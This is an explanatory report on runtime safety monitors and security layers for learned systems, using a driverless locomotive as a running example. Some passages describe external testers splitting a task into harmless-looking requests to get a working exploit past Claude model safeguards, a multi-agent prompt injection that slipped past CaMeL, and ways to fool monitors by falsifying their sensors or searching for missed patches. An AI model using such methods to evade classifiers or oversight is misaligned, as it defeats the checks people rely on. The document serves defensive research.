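In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5.1 is available to the public and blocks certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that access remains limited to vetted partners. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same way in June, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes.

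For cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 uses the same probe followed by a classifier. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This looks like Simplex, with a weaker model as the fallback, but the switching rule is itself a learned model, so nobody can prove that it will switch in every dangerous case. Anthropic accepts this uncertainty and has set a wide margin, so the classifiers also block some harmless work.

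A company can change the security layer without changing the model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that newer biology safeguards, which the company also applied to the already released Fable 5, intervene 85 per cent less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Anthropic also expects about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its programming tool than with the previous safeguards. Part of that reduction comes from a policy change that lets users search source code for vulnerabilities.

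These are the company's own figures. It also reported that at least 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions needed no fallback, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude Fable 5 is here*, so up to 5 per cent did. That is much higher than the 0.05 per cent of requests in the earlier study, though a session can contain many requests.

External testers spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal way around its safeguards. In ten sessions, they made progress using individually permissible requests, and in four of those they obtained a working exploit with the help of a weaker model. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the overall aim. Railway filters are also weak against sequences of ordinary commands.

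### Rules enforced outside the model

Some security rules do not require a classifier to recognise an attack. Google DeepMind's CaMeL protects agents (language models that can use tools such as email and databases) against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) contrasts it with defences that train or prompt the model to ignore such instructions but offer no formal guarantee.

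Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague called Julie a summary of all job applicants:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: fetch the records, summarise them, send the summary to Julie.
2. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the records and writes the summary.
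3. Conventional software runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks the security policy before every use of a tool.

If one of the records contains an instruction to email the data to a stranger, the planning model never receives it, and the second model, which processes the record, cannot send anything. The program has no step for emailing a stranger, so the attack fails however the attacker words it.

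These rules serve security, but they can stay fixed under the test at the start of this section. They depend on which data are trustworthy, and a new style of attack does not change that. The policies may change when staff or permissions change, but not in response to new exploits. A language-model system could therefore also have a stable core, with the classifiers around it.

However, the guarantee covers only one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, in which a coordinator fetched the applicants' records through a database agent and passed the summary to a notification agent. The notification agent treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, so its planning model read the hidden instruction and added an email to the attacker. The researchers fixed this by sending trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents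 through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0 per cent with separate channels. The extra protection made the agents somewhat less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

The same mistake could occur in the locomotive. If the message filter marks an image as "checked", the next component could treat this as "true" and rely on a manipulated image, even though the filter has verified only the image's source and format.

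CaMeL would not solve the problem of manipulated images. Untrusted data cannot add steps to the program, but they can determine which existing branch it follows. If the locomotive's program is "drive on if the track is clear, otherwise brake", a patch that hides a wagon makes the locomotive drive on, which the program allows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) addresses a similar problem in agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The agent sets its plan before it sees the screen, but the system also makes redundancy checks while the plan runs and aborts if one indicates an attack. On the locomotive, the laser provides the redundancy.

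### A single shell for accidents and attacks

In *Safe and secure system architectures for cyber-physical systems*, Furrer (2023) proposes the rival design, which puts all of this in one "protective shell" around the whole system. The shell compares the system's actual behaviour with the desired behaviour, using sensor values, log files, network traffic and information about the surroundings. If it finds an anomaly, it can block, correct or override what the system does. It contains plausibility checks, access control and learned anomaly detectors.

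The best argument for this design is that an anomaly alone does not show whether a fault or an attacker caused it. Suppose a wagon disappears from the camera image while the laser still registers something, and an unknown device has just joined the locomotive's network. A safety monitor might treat the disagreement as a sensor fault, and a security monitor might log the device as a minor irregularity. A shell that receives both signals can identify a probable attack and stop the locomotive sooner. The shell also has to act before anyone knows the cause, and in an emergency the right response is often the same for both. Having a single decision-maker also prevents two monitors from issuing conflicting commands.

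The argument is strong for detection but weaker for control. If one shell contains both the braking rule and the attack detectors, every new detector changes the component that the safety case depends on. With monthly updates and a four-month approval, the locomotive would always run with detectors at least four months old. Installing updates without approval would avoid the delay, but a faulty anomaly detector could then override the brakes.

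Furrer acknowledges that the shell adds complexity and may create new failures and enlarge the attack surface. His later preprint, *Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), calls intervention the riskiest phase because a machine's decision directly affects the physical world. It also describes a ship's collision-avoidance system that keeps learning at sea, which would be very hard to reconcile with a safety case approved only once. Neither paper tests a combined shell against separate layers.

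The locomotive can get much of the shell's advantage without merging the layers if the safety layer sends copies of its laser readings and alarms to the security layer over a one-way link. The security layer can then analyze the missing wagon, the laser reading and the unknown device together and request a stop. If the security layer fails or produces a wrong result, the braking rule still works from the laser alone.

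## What happens when an attacker controls what the safety monitor measures?

The locomotive's braking rule depends on a correct distance from the laser. Engineers allow for occasional laser errors in the safety case, for example with the earlier figure of one scan in a million. That figure covers errors caused by rain, dirt and electronic noise. An attacker who can falsify the laser's readings may falsify every scan while a wagon stands on the track, so these errors have no fixed rate that engineers could put in the safety case.

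If attackers can control what the safety monitor measures, the safety layer depends on defences that have to change as attacks change, so engineers cannot approve it just once. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) points out that railway safety engineering generally assumes failures are random, independent and statistically bounded. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) examines the same assumption in runtime assurance and works out how many falsified measurements a monitor can tolerate. It is a single-author preprint from autumn 2026 and has not been reviewed. Its figures come from a reference model of a mobile network, so they do not carry over to a locomotive, though its reasoning does.

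### Outvoting a false sensor

Suppose three sensors measure the length of clear track and an attacker controls one of them. If the other two read 60 metres and the compromised one reads 200, the monitor can use the reading that two sensors agree on. With only two sensors, one reading 60 metres and the other 200, the monitor can detect that something is wrong but cannot determine which reading is correct.

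A monitor needs 2q + 1 sensors measuring the same quantity to outvote q corrupted ones, because the q + 1 uncorrupted sensors are then in the majority. With only 2q sensors, the corrupted half could all report the same false value and tie the vote. Even uncorrupted sensors usually differ slightly, so the monitor would use the median reading. For example, if two of three sensors are uncorrupted and read 58 and 61 metres, the median stays within that range whatever the third sensor reports.

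Fewer sensors are enough if the operator can accept needless stops. The monitor can use the shortest reading, which is safe as long as at least one sensor is uncorrupted, so q + 1 sensors protect against q corrupted ones. With readings of 60 and 200 metres, it uses 60. But the attacker can also make the corrupted sensor read 5 metres and stop the locomotive on a clear track. With one corrupted sensor, two sensors in total are enough to protect people, but keeping the locomotive running as well takes three.

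Both counts depend on q, which no measurement of the laser can establish. Three identical lasers with the same software flaw may offer no more protection than one. Sensors that use different physical principles, such as a laser and a radar, are harder to corrupt at the same time. The safety case has to state the assumed q, and security engineers have to keep checking that it is realistic. If someone finds an exploit that corrupts two sensors at once, a guarantee that assumes at most one corrupted sensor no longer holds, even though the monitor has not changed.

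### When the sensors measure different things

When sensors measure different quantities, their type matters as well as their number. Suppose the monitor needs the distance to a stationary wagon and the locomotive's speed. It can calculate the speed from successive laser distance measurements, but it cannot calculate the distance from the speed alone. Control engineers call a system observable if its sensors, read over a period of time, determine its complete state. This system is therefore observable with one laser, but not with wheel-speed sensors alone, however many there are.

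A system is 2q-sparse observable if it stays observable after engineers remove any 2q sensors:

- With three lasers and one wheel sensor, at least one laser remains after the removal of any two sensors. The monitor can tolerate one corrupted sensor.
- With two lasers and three wheel sensors, removing both lasers leaves the distance unknown. The monitor cannot reliably identify even one corrupted sensor, although it has five in total.

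Al-Eryani uses a linear model in which the state x at step k+1 is x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k, where u_k is the controller's command. The sensors report y_k = Cx_k + a_k, where each row of C describes one sensor and a_k is the false data the attacker adds to at most q sensors. The system is 2q-sparse observable if the pair (A, C) remains observable no matter which 2q rows of C are removed.

The number is 2q because the monitor has to rule out competing explanations of the readings. Suppose two states each fit all but at most q of the sensors. The two sets of excluded sensors may differ, so together they contain at most 2q sensors, and all the remaining sensors fit both states. If the remaining sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same. Sensors can also fail to distinguish two situations when there is no attacker, but an attacker can create the ambiguity on purpose.

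Al-Eryani proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a monitor that never interrupts the controller while the system is within its trigger limits. The result assumes exact measurements and an immediate reaction. The proof of necessity also assumes that the learned controller can steer the system into the state that the sensors cannot reveal. In one set of tests, it could not when the model had only one or two actuators.

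### Only the safety-relevant quantity matters

The monitor needs only enough of the state to decide whether the system is safe. Suppose the locomotive also has one satellite receiver that reports its position in the yard. If an attacker corrupts the receiver, the monitor cannot recover the position, so even one corrupted sensor can prevent it from recovering the full state. But the braking rule uses only distance and speed. With three lasers, the monitor can still apply the rule correctly when any one sensor is corrupted.

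Engineers choose a matrix H that picks out the safety-relevant quantities and call the system safe while ‖Hx‖ stays below a limit. The condition is that after any 2q sensors are removed, the remaining sensors can still distinguish any two states with different Hx. If H picks out the whole state, this is the original condition. Engineers have to repeat the test whenever the safety rule changes. If they later add speed limits for parts of the yard, position becomes safety-relevant, and the tolerance falls to zero because there is only one receiver.

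The preprint's model has six mobile-network cells in a ring. A learned controller moves load between them, and the danger is overload. The monitor reads six measurements derived from handset reports and two counters calculated inside the base stations. The number of corrupted channels it can tolerate depends on the safety condition:

| Safety condition | Corrupted channels tolerated |
|---|---|
| Load within limits in all six cells | 1 |
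| Load within limits in one particular cell | 2 |
| Load within limits in two cells on opposite sides | 2 |
| Load within limits in three neighbouring or three alternating cells | 1 |
| Total load within limits | 3 |

The higher figures come from a monitor that protects less. The total load can be normal while one cell is overloaded, so an operator should choose a condition on the total load only if the total is all that matters. Al-Eryani also tested 32 other configurations. Using the total load raised the tolerance in 78 per cent of them, but never when the cells formed a one-way chain.

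### Sensors the attacker cannot reach

So far, we have assumed that the attacker can corrupt any q channels. In practice, engineers often know that the attacker cannot reach some of them. For example, a person with a few phones can influence handset reports but cannot write to a counter inside a base station.

With two such counters, this knowledge did not help in the model, and the monitor could still tolerate only one corrupted channel. With three, it could tolerate two corrupted channels if they might be anywhere, but all six handset channels if the attacker could reach only those. Load that leaves one cell arrives at its neighbours, so the three counters are enough to determine the load in all six cells, and the monitor can ignore the handsets.

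The number of corrupted channels the system could tolerate also depended on where the counters were. Two counters in neighbouring cells tolerated two corrupted channels, while two on opposite sides of the ring tolerated one. Al-Eryani warns that another layout could reverse this result, so engineers have to calculate the tolerance for each system.

For the locomotive, the equivalent is a laser sensor on its own sealed wiring. If that sensor is trustworthy and the monitor uses nothing else, corrupting the other sensors doesn't affect the braking rule. A few well-protected sensors are probably easier to justify in a safety case than a large set that relies on outvoting compromised ones, because engineers can inspect the wiring but can only estimate how many sensors an attacker might control.

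The calculation can overstate a system's tolerance to attack. When Al-Eryani estimated the model from recorded data, with an error of about 0.14 per cent, the calculated tolerance rose from one channel to three, although the real system had not changed. The error made hidden states appear visible through signals far weaker than real measurement noise. Engineers should therefore count a state as visible only if its effect exceeds a stated minimum. The analysis also assumes that the attacker always controls the same channels. According to the preprint, an attacker who switches between channels can defeat systems that withstand a fixed attack.

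### Why authentication does not settle the matter

An authenticated message can still be misleading. In the preprint's main example, the owner of a genuine phone deliberately causes poor reception. The phone reports it accurately, and the report passes every cryptographic check.

If an attacker creates a real condition, the monitor still receives correct information. When someone puts a box on the rails, the laser detects a real obstacle and the locomotive should stop. Al-Eryani simulated a similar attack on a mobile network, in which an attacker's devices added real traffic to one cell. The monitor intervened correctly with both two and five extra sessions per period, but the fallback only had enough capacity to cope with two. The locomotive could fail in the same way if someone greased the rails. The laser would measure the distance correctly and the monitor would trigger the brakes on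 time, but the wheels would slide.

An attack is worse if it disturbs the sensor itself. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which sound waves altered a motion sensor's readings. A sensor that signs its data would sign the false reading with its valid key. Signing the laser points in certified control therefore prevents forgery after the data leave the sensor, but not interference with the sensor itself.

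Comparing the reports of several components does not help if they all rely on the same false data. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scored five software agents by how well their reports matched the other agents' predictions. When one agent was wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. Under attack, every agent accurately reported what it had inferred from its data, and no score fell below 0.48 even though the network left its safe range. This kind of monitor needs some measurements that do not come from the agents.

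### The Triton intrusion

An attacker can take over the monitor itself instead of falsifying its sensors, as happened in the 2017 Triton attack on a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how the attackers moved from the office network through the plant's control network to its safety system, where they installed malware on safety controllers made by Schneider Electric. The malware gave them complete remote control of the safety system, so they could have prevented a shutdown when the plant needed one.

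The plant survived partly by luck. The malware contained bugs, several controllers detected an anomaly, and the plant automatically entered a safe state. Investigators looking into the shutdown then found the intruders. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute. The attackers later returned to a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

The controllers have a physical key switch that should be in "program" mode only while engineers are configuring them. According to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, the security company Dragos found that the switch was in that mode during the attack and that the safety system was connected to the operations network, against recommended practice.

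The FBI recommends that operators of all makes of safety controller:

- keep the safety system on an isolated network, with a one-way gateway for any data that other systems need from it
- control and regularly audit the keys, and display an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode
- lock the controllers in cabinets
- connect engineering workstations only to the safety network, and scan any storage media before using them there

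The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gave similar advice about the alarm, and told operators to remove and secure the key.

Most of these measures leave the safety program unchanged, which supports protecting a stable safety layer from outside. But Schneider Electric also had to correct the controller itself, and released the corrected version in June 2018, ten months after the August attack. Older versions were still in use in March 2022. The locomotive's monitor would need a similar key switch that allows changes only in the workshop and, like any frozen code, a replacement plan.

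### Acting on every state that fits the data

When the sensors disagree and the monitor cannot tell which are false, it can list every state that fits the data and act on the most dangerous one. Using the shortest distance is a simple example. Al-Eryani compared this approach with others in a simulated attack on two channels, one more than the model tolerates. The limit for safe operation was 1.

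| What the monitor does | Highest value reached | When the fallback took over |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one fitting state, chosen by the attacker | 52.9 | Never |
| Uses a best fit to all the readings | 0.77 | Step 14 |
| Switches as soon as the fitting states disagree | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Acts on the most dangerous fitting state | 0.58 | Step 13 |
| Does the same with an outdated estimate | 18.5 | Step 18 |

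The best fit also kept the system safe, but only against this one attack, and Al-Eryani advises against using it. The last row shows the danger of delay. Working out the state takes several readings, so the result describes a past state, which the monitor must project forward to the present before deciding.

Acting on the most dangerous fitting state is safe as long as the true state is among those the monitor considers. Noise then causes needless interventions instead of accidents. If the noise is at most v̄ over the observation period, the safety-relevant values of two fitting states can differ by up to

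D = 2v̄/γ

where γ measures how clearly the sensors reveal that value after the removal of any 2q of them. Suppose the controller may operate freely up to 0.20 and the monitor intervenes at 0.30. The monitor avoids needless interventions only if D is at most 0.10. With the model's γ of 0.913, noise of 0.03 gives a D of 0.066, which is acceptable. Noise of 0.1 gives 0.219, so the monitor may intervene when nothing is wrong.

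The attacker can still trigger the fallback at will by bringing the system into a state where the monitor must act. For the locomotive, this means unwanted stops.

Tan and colleagues built a filter on this principle for a drone. The filter received two copies of each of four measurements (the drone's position and speed in two directions) and allowed for one of the eight being false. It left out each measurement in turn and kept every state that fitted the other seven within the expected noise. It then chose, from the commands that were safe for all those states, the one closest to the desired command.

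The flight tests used a real drone that was meant to stay inside a square six metres wide. An ordinary safety filter let it leave the square under three of the four kinds of false position data tested. Once switched on, the new filter brought the drone back and kept it inside. However, the second set of measurements in these flights was a copy of the first, so the test did not include the normal disagreement between two real sensor units. The proof also assumes that at least one command is safe for every state that fits the measurements. When the filter found no such command, it made the drone hover, which corresponds to stopping the locomotive.

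### When the attack is in the image

These methods assume that some measurements are honest. If the only sensor is a camera, the attacker may be able to change the entire image. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, deal with this by limiting how much the attacker can change each pixel instead of how many sensors he controls. Their filter works in three steps:

1. It takes the received image and considers every original image that the attacker could have started from, given a maximum change ε per pixel.
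2. It uses a verification tool to calculate bounds on the network's output for all these images at once, then widens them by the network's known error on unaltered images.
3. It checks the proposed command against every state within the bounds. If any state could become unsafe, it replaces the command with the one that is best in the worst case.

Suppose the locomotive's network estimated that 80 metres of track were clear. If the verification tool showed that the original image could have produced any estimate from 62 to 90 metres, and the network's normal error was at most 5 metres, the true distance would be between 57 and 95 metres. The filter would use 57 metres, which is just enough for the 55-metre stopping distance at 10 m/s.

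In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing along a runway, small changes to the camera image made the unprotected aircraft leave the runway, while the GUARDIAN filter kept it on. Each step took about 0.032 seconds. At one point the filter could not rule out that the aircraft had already left the runway, but a full right turn was the correct response for every possible position. If the bounds on its position had been so wide that it might have been near either edge, no single turn would have been safe. This is less of a problem for a locomotive because braking is nearly always the safe response.

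The guarantee holds only if the attacker's changes stay within the limit ε. A printed patch can change some pixels completely, so the guarantee does not cover it. The test images were only 8 by 16 pixels, and the calculation would take longer for the larger network that a real camera needs. Engineers would also have to measure the network's normal error again after each retraining. GUARDIAN is a promising way to make a camera more useful, but the system still needs a second sensor.

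### Supervising trains as a last defence

*Safety Monitoring for Future Train Control Systems* (2026) argues that railways will soon need additional safety supervision because security attacks are becoming more threatening and driverless systems are more complex. It proposes cloud-based monitoring of the whole railway with a digital twin, a computer model that follows the real railway using live data.

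This could work against new attacks because the supervisor checks for the dangerous result rather than the method of attack. If an intruder used valid commands to route two trains onto the same track, a rule about train positions could detect the hazard. *Rule-based Anomaly Detection for Railway Signalling Networks* supports part of this argument, since its rules detected attacks of this kind.

In practice, digital twins used for security mostly diagnose problems or help with recovery, according to *BALLAST* (2026). It proposes a more active use, in which the twin checks each automatic security response before it takes effect to make sure it will not endanger the physical process. A railway could use this to test whether blocking a suspicious connection would cut off a train's emergency messages.

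If a cloud-based railway supervisor gets its train positions from the signalling network that the attacker controls, it will, like any other monitor given false inputs, report the railway as safe while trains approach each other. The cloud service also adds another connection to attack and a source of delay. If the supervisor can stop trains, attackers may try to trigger those stops. In Poland in 2023, attackers reportedly halted trains by sending radio stop commands, which the old radio system accepted without authentication. Athar and colleagues cite this as an example of a fail-safe function being used to disrupt service. A railway supervisor should therefore authenticate incoming commands, use some sensors outside the signalling network, and leave emergency braking to equipment on the train that works without the cloud.

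## How can the two layers be verified, separately and together?

A monitor with trustworthy sensors can still fail if engineers gave it the wrong rule, made a mistake in its program, or overestimated how many dangers it detects. Engineers can prove that the program follows its rule, but they need trials to measure how often a laser fails to detect a person lying on the track. Good evidence about each layer is not enough to verify the whole system, because the learned model and the monitor may fail in the same situations, and any update can break a connection between them.

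### Stating what the monitor should check

Before engineers can verify a monitor, they have to write down the condition it should check, and many find this hard. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) identifies 17 challenges, based on interviews with ten people who work with learned models in critical systems. Two of them were academic researchers. The five companies involved work on products such as cars, telecommunication networks and industrial cameras.

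Five interviewees had trouble choosing what the monitor should measure and where to set the limit. They could get a confidence score from the network, but did not know how it related to correct behaviour. Four could see only the network's inputs and outputs, so they could not analyse how it might fail. One blamed this partly on a supplier who would not reveal the details. Interviewees also worried that a car's computer has little capacity to spare and that a second check rejects some correct detections.

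One function developer objected to moving responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, and argued that the two should share it. Heyn and colleagues likewise recommend dividing the safety requirements between them, which could make the monitor smaller and faster. The two-layer proposal places these requirements on the monitor alone, because a safety requirement on the network would mean reopening the safety case at every retraining. That seems right for the locomotive, whose braking rule is simple to compute, but is less convincing where no simple monitor can recognise the danger. The interview study is small, and company contacts suggested the interviewees, so it cannot establish how common these problems are.

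Writing the condition in a formal language removes some ambiguity but can introduce new mistakes. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu describe a monitor for a neural network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centre line of a runway. One rule should raise an alarm if a large heading error lasts more than ten seconds. With e for the heading error, the paper's formula is

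always (|e| > 10° until, within 9 seconds, |e| ≤ 8°)

Under the usual meaning of "until", the error must stay above 10 degrees until it drops to 8 or less. An error of 9 degrees meets neither condition, so a monitor that followed the formula literally would raise an alarm at once. The rule should be conditional, so that whenever the error exceeds 10 degrees, it must drop to 8 or less within 9 seconds. The software may use a correct version, but a proof that the program follows the printed formula would not reveal the mistake.

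He et al. used simulations to choose some of the monitor's limits. They varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, and counted the runs in which it stayed within a given distance of the centre line. With a limit of 30 feet almost no runs succeeded, and with 40 feet about half did. These success rates depend on the network steering the aircraft, so engineers would have to repeat the analysis after retraining it. The locomotive's limit comes from its brakes, so retraining does not affect it.

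### What a proof about the monitor's program establishes

To prove that a program follows the locomotive's braking rule, engineers use a tool that treats speed and distance as unknowns and checks the result for every permitted pair of values, whereas tests cover only the pairs that someone tries.

For example, the program might store speed in centimetres per second and square it in a 16-bit variable, which holds numbers up to 65,535. At 10 m/s the square is 1,000,000, but the variable keeps only 16,960, the remainder after division by 65,536. The program then calculates a braking distance of 85 centimetres instead of 50 metres. Every test at up to 2.5 m/s would pass. A test at full speed would expose this mistake, but other mistakes may occur only at a few combinations of speed and distance. In either case, an attempt to prove the program correct would fail and point to the mistake.

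The proof depends on the braking rate, the laser's accuracy and the processor's timing, which engineers have to establish by means other than the proof. The rule must also be right. In the slides *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby calls software "perfect" only if it will never fail in operation. He judges failure against the critical claims in the safety case, because the software's specification may be flawed.

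The survey *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) distinguishes between testing a learned model on data kept out of its training and formally proving that it has a stated property. A proof needs a precisely stated property, and "recognises every obstacle" is not precise enough. Engineers can sometimes prove that slightly brightening each pixel of one image does not change the model's answer, but this covers only images very close to that one.

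The size of modern networks also makes them hard to verify. According to *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, traditional proof methods already struggle with ordinary programs of several thousand lines, while modern networks have millions or billions of neurons. Even methods designed for neural networks can handle only a limited number of neurons or changeable inputs. Test coverage is hard to define because neurons, unlike variables in an ordinary program, have no clear meaning, so activating every neuron may reveal little about the behaviour that matters.

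The same limits apply to monitors that learn from data. Engineers can prove that an activation-box monitor correctly checks whether an activation is inside the box, but they cannot prove that the model's answer is correct when it is inside. They have to test the monitor to find out how many errors it detects.

### How many trials a detection rate needs

Suppose engineers stage n dangerous situations and the monitor detects every one. If its true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

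With no misses in 3,000 trials, engineers can claim a miss rate of at most 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. At ten trials a day, this takes 300 days. Lowering that bound to 0.01 per cent requires 30,000 trials without a miss, which would take more than eight years. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, or 0.16 per cent for 3,000 trials.

Testing the message filter for wrongly blocked scans was much quicker, because the laser produces 30,000 valid scans in 50 minutes. Dangerous situations are scarce, and engineers cannot make up for this by counting every scan as a separate trial. A five-minute approach to one wagon produces 3,000 scans, but they are nearly identical and so amount to little more than one trial.

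The bound also holds only for the mix of situations in the test. If just 20 of the 3,000 trials took place in fog, a result with no misses supports only the claim that the miss rate in fog is below 14 per cent. If engineers adjust the monitor after a miss, they need new trials, because repeating the old ones might show only that the adjustment works for those cases.

The calculation doesn't hold for an attacker, because he chooses the situation. Suppose there are a million different printable patches and the monitor misses 100 of them. A random patch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, so a test with 3,000 random patches would probably find no misses. But an attacker with a copy of the monitor can try patches on a computer until one works. At 100 attempts per second, a blind search takes less than two minutes on average, and more sophisticated searches are faster. He can then use the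 successful patch every time, so the monitor misses all of his attacks.

Engineers therefore need other evidence for the security layer. They can check whether each release meets the interface contract, repeat every known attack, and pay skilled testers to look for new ones. They can also prove simple properties, such as that the message filter discards every command not on its list. But a week without a successful attack does not give a failure rate, because the next tester may find an attack that earlier testers missed.

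### Why the failure rates do not simply multiply

A demand is an occasion when the locomotive has to react to something. Suppose the network fails on one demand in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 per cent of demands. If they fail independently, both fail on 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 of demands, or one in 100,000.

But suppose the monitor misses half of the cases in which the network fails. In 100,000 demands, the network fails 100 times and the monitor misses 50 of those failures, so both fail on one demand in 2,000. The monitor may still miss only 1,000 of the 100,000 demands overall, the same 1 per cent. Testing the monitor alone would not reveal that the combined system fails 50 times as often as the rate obtained by multiplying the two separate failure rates.

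In the slides *Architecture Arguments and Confidence*, Rushby gives a formula from Littlewood and Miller for two redundant software channels, A and B:

probability that both fail = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the channels' overall failure probabilities, and θ_A and θ_B are their probabilities of failing on a particular kind of demand. The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both. Rushby notes that the same reasoning applies to a system and its monitor.

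For example, suppose one demand in ten occurs in fog. In fog the network fails 1 per cent of the time and the monitor 10 per cent, while neither fails in clear weather. Their overall failure rates are 0.1 and 1 per cent, as before. Even if their failures are independent within the fog, both fail on 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of all demands. This is ten times the 0.00001 given by multiplying their overall failure rates, and the difference of 0.00009 is the covariance.

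The covariance can also be negative, which makes the system safer than it would be under independence. For example, darkness hides obstacles from a camera but hardly affects a laser, so a laser monitor may work best where the camera's network fails most often. Engineers should consider this when choosing a monitor, but the covariance is hard to estimate.

Engineers can test the monitor on just the demands where the network fails. To support a miss rate of at most 1 per cent, the monitor must catch about 300 network failures without a miss. A network that fails once in 1,000 demands takes roughly 300,000 demands to produce that many failures. Engineers may have to repeat the test after retraining the network, because Terrosi and colleagues found that a monitor can prevent a smaller share of crashes when its network improves.

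### A monitor that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) avoids measuring this overlap. It assumes an ordinary, complex channel A that probably contains faults, and a channel B so simple and thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state. On the locomotive, A would be the network with its driving software, and B the monitor's program. According to *Developing Confidence in Certain Architectures Through Practical Statistical Reasoning*, the calculation requires a system with a guaranteed safe state, which for the locomotive is a standstill.

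Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and q_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. The probability that the system fails on a random demand is then at most p_A × q_B. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
2. Channel B can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. Whether B is imperfect does not depend on the current demand. A demand that is hard for A therefore does not make B any more likely to be imperfect, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

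The bound is cautious because it allows for an imperfect B that fails every time A does. If p_A is 1 in 1,000 and q_B is 1 in 100, the result is again one failure in 100,000 demands, but without assuming that the channels fail independently. However, this figure averages over a 99 per cent chance that the monitor's program always works and a 1 per cent chance that the system fails as often as once in 1,000 demands. In the second case, every locomotive with that program has the same problem.

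Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues confirm that their product is a valid bound when B may be perfect. But according to the paper's catalogue summary, an assessor's beliefs about the two values are not independent. For example, incomplete hazard analysis could make both channels worse than expected.

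Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the hazard analysis was good:

| Hazard analysis | Assessor's belief | p_A | q_B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.0000025 |
| Poor | 10% | 0.0055 | 0.055 | 0.0003025 |
| Weighted average | | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0000325 |

The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the average product is about 1 in 31,000, roughly three times the earlier bound. It is also unclear how to arrive at a figure such as 1 per cent for q_B. More thorough verification justifies more confidence, but engineers have to judge how much.

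For the locomotive, the argument covers faults in the monitor's program but not in its laser, because no sensor is perfect. Fog can affect both the laser and the camera, so engineers still have to measure how often both sensors miss the same obstacle. The argument also does not suit learned monitors. According to *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, failures in learned models are so easy to find that a perfect model is unlikely to exist for a real task.

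A possibly perfect monitor is particularly useful against attacks on the network. An attacker who makes the network fail every time raises p_A to 1, but q_B stays at 1 in 100. If the claim of perfection covers every input, the monitor's program still has a 99 per cent chance of stopping the locomotive. If the attacker falsifies the laser's readings instead, even a perfect program makes the wrong decision.

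### What to check again after an update

Even if engineers have verified both layers thoroughly, an update can invalidate part of the evidence. For the locomotive, they could divide the work as follows:

| What changed | What engineers check again | What can remain valid |
|---|---|---|
| Security layer | Every limit in the interface contract; every type of safety message; the path from the laser to the brakes; whether the laser and the camera now depend on a shared component | The proof of the braking program and the braking trials |
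| Learned model | Its errors for each kind of obstacle; any miss rate measured with the old model; any monitor that uses the model's activations; the reference value for the integrity check | Evidence that covers every possible model |
| Surrounding software, such as drivers and the operating system | Timing; isolation between the model and the monitor; the units and meaning of every field the monitor reads; the path from the laser to the brakes | The proof of the rule, if its assumptions about the computer still hold |

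The path from the laser to the brakes appears twice because it can break while everything seems to work. In the October preprint *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) studied this kind of failure in software for language-model systems. Starting mainly from public records of repairs, Liao confirmed 18 cases in 11 groups of software projects. In each case, the monitor was still in place, but it did not receive the data it needed or its alarm had no effect. Fourteen of the failures affected a decision to block, interrupt or otherwise control what the system did.

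In one case, a detector in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding filters to language models, found a forbidden pattern in a model's output and reported a match. But the output went through because the software did not connect the match to the decision to block, a fault that a better detector would not have fixed.

Liao sorts the cases by the connection that broke. Each type could also occur on the locomotive:

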